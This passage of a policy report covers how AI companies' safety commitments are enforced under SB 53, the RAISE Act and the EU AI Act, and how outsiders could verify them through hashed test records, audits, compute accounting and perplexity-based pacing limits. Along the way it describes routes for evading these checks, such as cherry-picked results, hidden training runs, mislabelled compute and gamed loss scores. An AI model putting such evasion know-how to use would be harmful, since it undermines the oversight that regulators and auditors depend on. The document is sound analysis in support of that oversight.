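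On 12 November, four non-profits used the same California law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They can't sue under SB 53, but private groups can sue for unfair competition if they have lost money or property because of it. An advocacy group may find that condition hard to meet.

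A state can also extract promises when a company needs something from it. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's office finished negotiating over OpenAI's plan to restructure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists, among the concessions the state secured, a promise that "safety will be prioritized". A promise to a regulator carries more weight than one in a blog post. But the state had this leverage because OpenAI's parent was a charity, and it has no equivalent leverage over Google or Meta.

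### New York and the European Union

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Much of the legislation that followed was similarly cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

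New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

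The European Union's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they are doing so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

The code also limits which risks a company can leave out. Signatories set their own thresholds, but they must all assess the same four risks, which are the four in OpenAI's framework. Cohere skipped self-replicating AI in the framework it wrote for Seoul because it found the research immature. A signatory can't skip loss of control for that reason.

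Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The commission can fine a company for refusing to provide evidence, whereas California's attorney general has to seek it through subpoenas.

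European regulators may know more than the public about OpenAI's missing tiers. OpenAI describes its public framework as a summary of its EU framework. It also promises to plan and carry out fixes for any breach of the European code that it finds in its yearly review, but makes no such promise about SB 53. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra, the assessment may be in a report to European regulators that the public can't read.

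Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, although Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill. Federal law can override SB 53, so a new federal law could strengthen these duties or remove them.

### Whether a million dollars deters a breach

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of being fined, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to be fined, one violation wouldn't deter it from a breach worth more than that.

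The maximum fine of $1 million is very little for these companies. A company needs revenue of at least $500 million a year to count as large, so even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in less than eighteen hours.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue can release a model a week early by skipping a test its framework requires (the numbers in this example are invented). Its weekly revenue is about $192 million, so if the new model raises that by 5 percent, the extra week is worth about $9.6 million. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be to outweigh the gain. It assumes the court imposes the maximum fine and that California could prove 100,000 separate violations of its unfair competition law, at $2,500 each.

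| Law | Largest fine in the example | Chance of a fine needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, three violations | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| California's unfair competition law | $250 million | About 4 percent |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | About 3 percent |

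SB 53 might deter companies more if a court counted each omission as a separate violation. The law doesn't specify whether three releases that each lack four risk tiers would be three violations or twelve. But with a 20 percent chance of a fine, it would take 49 violations, each fined at the full amount, to deter the early release in this example.

The law is better suited to enforcing duties that cost companies little to meet. Writing a page about loss of control might cost a company $20,000 in staff time, and a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine would offset the saving from skipping it. But the fine depends on the violation's severity, so a missing page might cost only $100,000, and the chance of a fine would then have to be 20 percent. A company also gains more from omitting the page if the results were embarrassing.

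A company is fined only if someone notices the breach, the attorney general sues, and the state wins. If the chances of these steps were, for illustration, 90, 10 and 50 percent, the chance of a fine would be 4.5 percent, and the expected fine under SB 53's $1 million maximum would be at most $45,000. Anyone can notice that a system card is missing a section, so the least likely step in that case is probably the decision to sue. If someone inside the company switches off a safeguard, the least likely step is that the breach is noticed. This is one reason SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more than the size of its fines.

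The formula leaves out consequences that may worry a company more than the fine. A lawsuit gives the state access to internal records, and what it finds can support other claims. Customers may leave, and staff who joined because they believed in the company's promises may quit. Most companies also follow most of their rules without calculating whether doing so is worthwhile. SB 53 can help such a company by giving its safety staff a legal argument against a rushed launch. It is much less likely to restrain a company that has decided the launch is worth the risk.

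### Whether the law rewards vague rules

Two companies might both plan to test every new model for about four weeks. One writes in its framework that it "will test each model for at least four weeks before release", and the other writes that it "will test models as appropriate". If both release a model after three weeks of testing, they have taken the same risk, but only the first has clearly broken the law. A lawyer would probably advise a third company to use the vague wording.

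OpenAI's two frameworks fit this worry. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, but the framework it wrote for SB 53 has no equivalent. In the SB 53 framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but the document mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed outside the company. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" outside experts' views, so it could comply without consulting any. When OpenAI announced the SB 53 framework, it said the Preparedness Framework included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

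Anthropic also has separate documents for its legal framework and its voluntary policy. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Both companies' best-known promises about dangerous models are therefore in documents that they don't present as their legal frameworks.

This doesn't prove that SB 53 made anyone's rules vaguer. Companies were already writing "as appropriate" in their Seoul commitments, before any law could penalize them for breaking a specific promise. They also have an ordinary reason to keep a separate legal document, because regulators define the covered models and risks differently than they do. The clearest evidence would be a company admitting that it removed a precise rule from its legal framework to avoid liability, which no company is likely to do.

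SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary documents, because it bans misleading statements by large developers about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. The law defines a framework by its contents, as documented procedures for managing those risks, and OpenAI wrote that its two documents "together describe" its practices, so the attorney general could argue that both are binding. OpenAI would reply that it clearly named one of them as its legal framework, and a court could reasonably agree.

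SB 53 puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. The framework must describe the company's approach to all ten required subjects, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. But a company may be able to meet this requirement with a description that commits it to very little. The law also instructs courts to read it broadly to achieve its purposes. This might help the state against a company that relies on its own unclear wording, though no court has yet decided how much.

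Vague rules also hurt the companies. The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework helped it defend itself in February, but it also let Midas challenge the company and led to headlines about a possible breach of the law. With a precise rule, OpenAI could have settled the argument quickly by pointing to the test result. A company that is confident of keeping its promises therefore benefits from making them easy to check, though one that expects to need flexibility will want to keep them vague.

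A legislature could reduce the reward for vagueness without choosing the thresholds itself. It could name the risks that every large developer must assess, as the European code does, and require developers to publish a result for each risk at every launch. A company could answer "not assessed" if it gave its reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to publish either a finding about loss of control for GPT-6 Astra or an admission that it had none. The law could also lower the fine for a company that reports its own breach before anyone else finds it. SB 53 has no such discount, so a company that discovers it has broken a precise rule has a legal reason to keep quiet.

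## Verification methods matched to each kind of promise

A fine or a lawsuit works only if somebody can establish what the company did, and the way to establish it depends on the evidence available for each kind of promise. Keeping a promise to publish a framework produces a document, while keeping a promise not to train a dangerous model produces very little evidence apart from chips that are idle or used for something else.

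| Promise | Method | What is inspected, and by whom | What it proves | What it misses | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To publish a document | Public register | The text and all its earlier versions; anyone | Whether, when and in what words the company published it | Whether the company follows it | In pieces |
| To run a test or stay below a score | Time-stamped records, with some tests repeated | Test plans, results and the model; an outside evaluator | That a record existed by a certain date, and that a result can be reproduced | Tests left out of the record; abilities the tests don't bring out | Repeats yes; time-stamping apparently not |
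| To follow an internal process | Compliance review or wider audit | Logs, decisions and staff; an accounting firm with an AI evaluator | Whether staff took the required steps in the cases sampled | Systems missing from the list; skilled concealment | In part |
| To spend resources | Compute accounting | Chip inventories and job records; an auditor | How much computing power a team received | Mislabelled work; undeclared chips | Mostly on paper |
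| To refrain from something | Compute monitoring and staff-like access | Data centres, training records and staff; evaluators and governments | That the known sites did no forbidden work | Secret sites; progress that uses little computing power | Mostly on paper |

Some promises need several methods of verification. To check the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, an outsider would need the test result, the record of the decision and some assurance that training stopped.

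### A public register

A standing register would record the exact words of each promise on the day the company makes it. Its keeper, perhaps a university, would give the promise a permanent number and note who must do what, to which models, by when, with what public evidence and what exceptions. The keeper would mark anything the company hadn't specified as missing.

If the company revised the promise, the keeper would add the new version with its date, keep the old one, and note anything the company could now do that the old version ruled out. On the due date, the keeper would ask for evidence and record the promise as kept, broken, revised before it applied, or impossible to check.

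AGORA already archives the texts, METR lists safety frameworks, and Anthropic dates the versions of its own, but nobody appears to combine these into one record for the whole industry. A register that copied company web pages every day would have recorded both Anthropic's removal of its White House page and the newer xAI frameworks that the Future of Life Institute missed.

### Test records that nobody can quietly rewrite

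A company can prove that a test result existed on a certain date without revealing the result. It would work like this:

1. Before testing, the company writes down every test it will run, the model version, and the score that would require stronger safeguards.
2. It puts this plan, and later each result, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's string.
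3. It publishes each string immediately, on a dated site it doesn't control, and keeps the file private.
4. Later, an auditor receives the file, computes the string again and compares the two.

The company should add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file held only a percentage, a rival could hash every possible percentage and see which one matched.

For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card. If Google had published the strings for its test results on launch day, readers of the card could have confirmed that the results weren't written after the launch.

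But a company could hash a false result, or run a test five times and record only the most reassuring score. Committing to a test plan in advance makes selective reporting harder, but ruling it out requires access to records of what ran on the company's computers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more ambitious versions, such as tamper-evident logs covering a company's whole computing infrastructure, but describes them as infeasible as of January 2026. The simple version needs no new technology, but no frontier company appears to have adopted it for safety tests.

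### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. SaferAI's grades were instead meant to assess whether the frameworks themselves are good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how a compliance review could work.

The company first chooses a reviewer. One suggestion is to pair a Big Four accounting firm with an AI evaluator such as METR, so that the team would know how to check procedures and test models.

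The reviewer then turns the framework into controls, which are specific things that should be true if the company is following it. For Anthropic's promise to block help with biological weapons, the controls might be that a named person keeps a list of every platform where people can use the model, that the filters run on all of them, and that someone sends a forbidden question through each one every week and logs the answer. A reviewer who checked these would have had a good chance of finding Anthropic's eleven-month gap, provided the list included the contractors' platforms.

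Reviewers can use policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews, or the technical systems themselves. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer relies on policies and organisation charts, and the company discloses only that a review took place. That would add little to what outsiders can already read. In the comprehensive version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

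The review itself may change how employees behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, for instance by putting less in writing.

Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025, but most of the published exercises are not compliance reviews. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only risk assessments, reviews of companies' own risk assessments, and model evaluations as past work. These can reveal a broken rule, but they mainly assess how dangerous the models are. The three-week tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to compliance reviews, though each covered only a small part of what a framework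 requires.

### How many records to check

Reviewers can't read everything, but a fairly small random sample will usually reveal a common failure. Suppose a framework requires a signed safety approval each time staff start using a new model internally, and one approval in ten is missing. If the reviewer checks *n* cases at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If the reviewer picks 22 cases, the chance that none has a gap is 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the reviewer finds a gap about 90 percent of the time. The formula treats each pick as independent, which is a good approximation for a long list. For a list of 100 cases with ten approvals missing, the chance of finding a gap rises to about 93 percent.

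Rarer failures require larger samples. If only one approval in a hundred were missing, the reviewer would need to check 230 cases for the same 90 percent chance of finding one. If all 22 sampled cases have approvals, others could still be missing, but the reviewer would probably have noticed if a tenth or more were.

Sampling works only if the reviewer picks from a complete list. Suppose staff started using new models 200 times but obtained only 180 approvals. If the company gives the reviewer a list of the 180 approvals, even checking all of them won't reveal the 20 that are missing. The reviewer has to build the list from a separate source, such as records of which models ran on the company's computers, and then ask for the approval for each model.

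The reviewer also has to choose the cases. If the company chooses, it can avoid the gaps, and the calculation no longer applies.

### Audits with different levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against the law and the industry's best standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one product can be misleading. A company might defend its public chatbot well but leave its model weights easy to steal, and a thief could then use the model without any of the chatbot's safeguards.

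They define four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out.

| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months with several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already piloted |
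| 2, moderate | Months with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
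| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper's dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon, and it describes its cost figures as very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the frontier.

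METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was similar to a level 2 audit in access and length, but it covered only the speed of the company's research. A level 2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions and whether it follows its own rules. AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, plans to help with further pilots. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the aim is to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and that AVERI isn't mainly trying to be an auditor itself.

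Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to specify the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and to lapse automatically if those change. A finding that filters ran on every platform, for example, should lapse when the company adds a platform.

The paper's many authors include staff of METR and other organisations that could expect to do some of this work, so they aren't disinterested. But they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss, and their proposal offers little support to a company that wants a quick certificate of good behaviour.

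### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its chips, to confirm that it used them as it said and to look for large jobs it didn't mention. Suppose a company promises a fifth of its computing to safety research. If it runs 10,000 chips for a 720-hour month, it has 7.2 million chip-hours, and the safety team should get 1.44 million. If the job records show that the team got 108,000, its share was 1.5 percent instead of the promised 20 percent.

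Now suppose the recorded jobs add up to 6.9 million chip-hours. The other 300,000 might be idle time, repairs or a secret project. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing hours allow about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half a percent of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, so the gap is far too small to hide a training run of that size.

The unexplained gap could still hide an important training run. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, but an auditor who looked only for enormous training runs would have missed them. As methods become more efficient, the gap has to shrink.

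A company could also label ordinary product research as safety research, and the totals would still add up. To catch this, the auditor would have to sample the jobs and ask the safety team what it received.

If an auditor doesn't trust the company's own records, the hardware might provide some. The think tank IFP describes four approaches:

- Meters in a data centre record power use and similar signals, from which an inspector infers what kind of work is running.
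- Secure parts of the chips themselves confirm facts about how someone is using them.
- Inspectors automatically rerun a small random share of the jobs and check that the results match, without seeing the sensitive data.
- A trusted AI system reads the private records, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and has its memory wiped.

IFP considers none of these mature and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. A single rack-scale system for prototyping can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes prizes for teams that cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught, which seems sensible because the technology's users would have strong reasons to cheat.

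Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a related method, using software that lets an evaluator and a company work inside a protected area of a chip so that neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials have so far used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Promises to slow down if others do

A promise to slow or stop if others do is the hardest to verify and would require all these methods. Several people and groups called for something like this in 2026. In June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, The Decoder reported. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research.

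By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, company leaders were more direct. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed first placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

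IFP notes that "pacing" could mean almost anything and suggests a more specific version. Experts would define which kinds of automated research are too risky and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would move chips and staff to safety research, protecting society, or putting existing AI to use. Progress could still be faster than it is today.

Verifying a conditional promise between two companies requires checking whether the trigger has occurred and whether each company has stopped work. The companies would need to agree on a stopping date, so that neither waits for the other, and have evaluators inside both confirm on that day that the work had ended.

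They would also need fast checks. In such a close race, a company that cheated between quarterly inspections could gain most of a lead before anyone noticed. This is a strong reason to prefer evaluators who are always present, which Amodei describes as the key to making any pacing promise verifiable. These evaluators could tell the other companies that a company was still stopped without sharing any of its research. But only Anthropic has announced such access, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

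It's also hard to tell from a data centre whether a company has paused training. A paused company would probably use its chips to serve customers. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, also involves generating huge numbers of answers, so the two might be hard to tell apart by power use. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't confirm how much work stopped or for how long, but an auditor with the job records could do so fairly quickly.

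### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of limits instead of a simple pause. Pachocki suggested on 22 November that companies adopt common limits based largely on perplexity, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a set milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

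Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over *N* pieces is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely pieces each time. Lower is better.

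OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematics problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in loss matter a great deal.

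The measure does have an advantage over counting operations, because a more efficient method can get under a limit on them but the improvement will still show up in the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks the measure is better than compute alone for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure supports this.

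Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is well supported. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished them. Kaplan warns that if companies responded to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, that might be the more dangerous path.

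A company close to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and it could usually game the test easily, for example by choosing stranger code. Each company also uses its own code, so their scores aren't comparable even if everyone is honest.

An outside body could fix some of this by keeping one secret set of recent text and testing every company's model on it. It would have to score the models per character, because companies split text into pieces of different sizes. It would also need to know that it had received each company's best model. Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the November one scored much higher than anything the company had released. A limit on released models alone would not have applied to it.

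No single measure would be enough. Loss can reveal efficiency gains that a compute limit misses, capability tests can reveal gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, and compute accounting can help find models that nobody submitted for testing. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside the companies.

| Proposal | What companies would need | What countries would need |
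|---|---|---|
| Pause if others pause | A shared trigger and start date; evaluators in every company; continuous checks of training | Confidence that no large secret data centre exists; inspections or reliable monitoring of the known ones |
| Capability limits based on perplexity | One secret test text; proof that each company submitted its best model; other tests for reinforcement learning; an agreed judge of the monitoring milestone | A tester that every country trusts with unreleased models |
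| Limits on automated research | A definition of the risky work; access to job records and staff | A way to tell risky research from ordinary use of the same chips |

A promise can't be verified unless its terms can be tested. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Without a test for superintelligence or for surrendering control, no inspector could determine whether a company had broken this commitment.

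Promises between countries are harder to verify than promises by companies, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can hide one from its own evaluators. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. Better technology would allow narrower limits, but only if each side were confident that the other had declared all its big sites. IFP proposes that intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites using satellites, intercepted communications and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material.

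Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't verify that either has stopped training.

### What checking costs

A level 2 audit might cost about $1 million, which would be negligible for the largest companies and the smallest of their concerns about an audit. The fee would be a greater burden for smaller companies, because some of the work is the same whatever the company's size.

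Companies have reason to keep details of training and computing secret, because those details are valuable to rivals. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and Anthropic had a similar motive for redacting METR's findings. Auditors can protect much of this information by working on the company's premises or splitting sensitive material between teams. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Companies would then gain less from withholding information than they do under most trackers.

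Auditors can also compromise a company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they report, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's data. This risk is a reason to choose reviewers carefully but a poor reason to have none, because the company can log every file a reviewer opens and limit what each person sees, and a good review may find weaknesses before a thief does.

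Capture is harder to prevent, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would bar auditors from holding a stake in the companies they audit or depending heavily on one client, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and those companies. They also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Above all, they want to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

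Of the burdens an audit imposes, companies are likely to resist delay most. A level 2 audit takes months, and some companies release new models every few weeks, so requiring a full audit before every launch would stop most launches. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the check to how fast things change: a deep review of the company once or twice a year, a shorter one for each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight. Most launches could then go ahead on schedule. But if a review found that a company had skipped a key safeguard, the company would have to delay something until it had fixed the problem, and it should agree in advance on what to delay.
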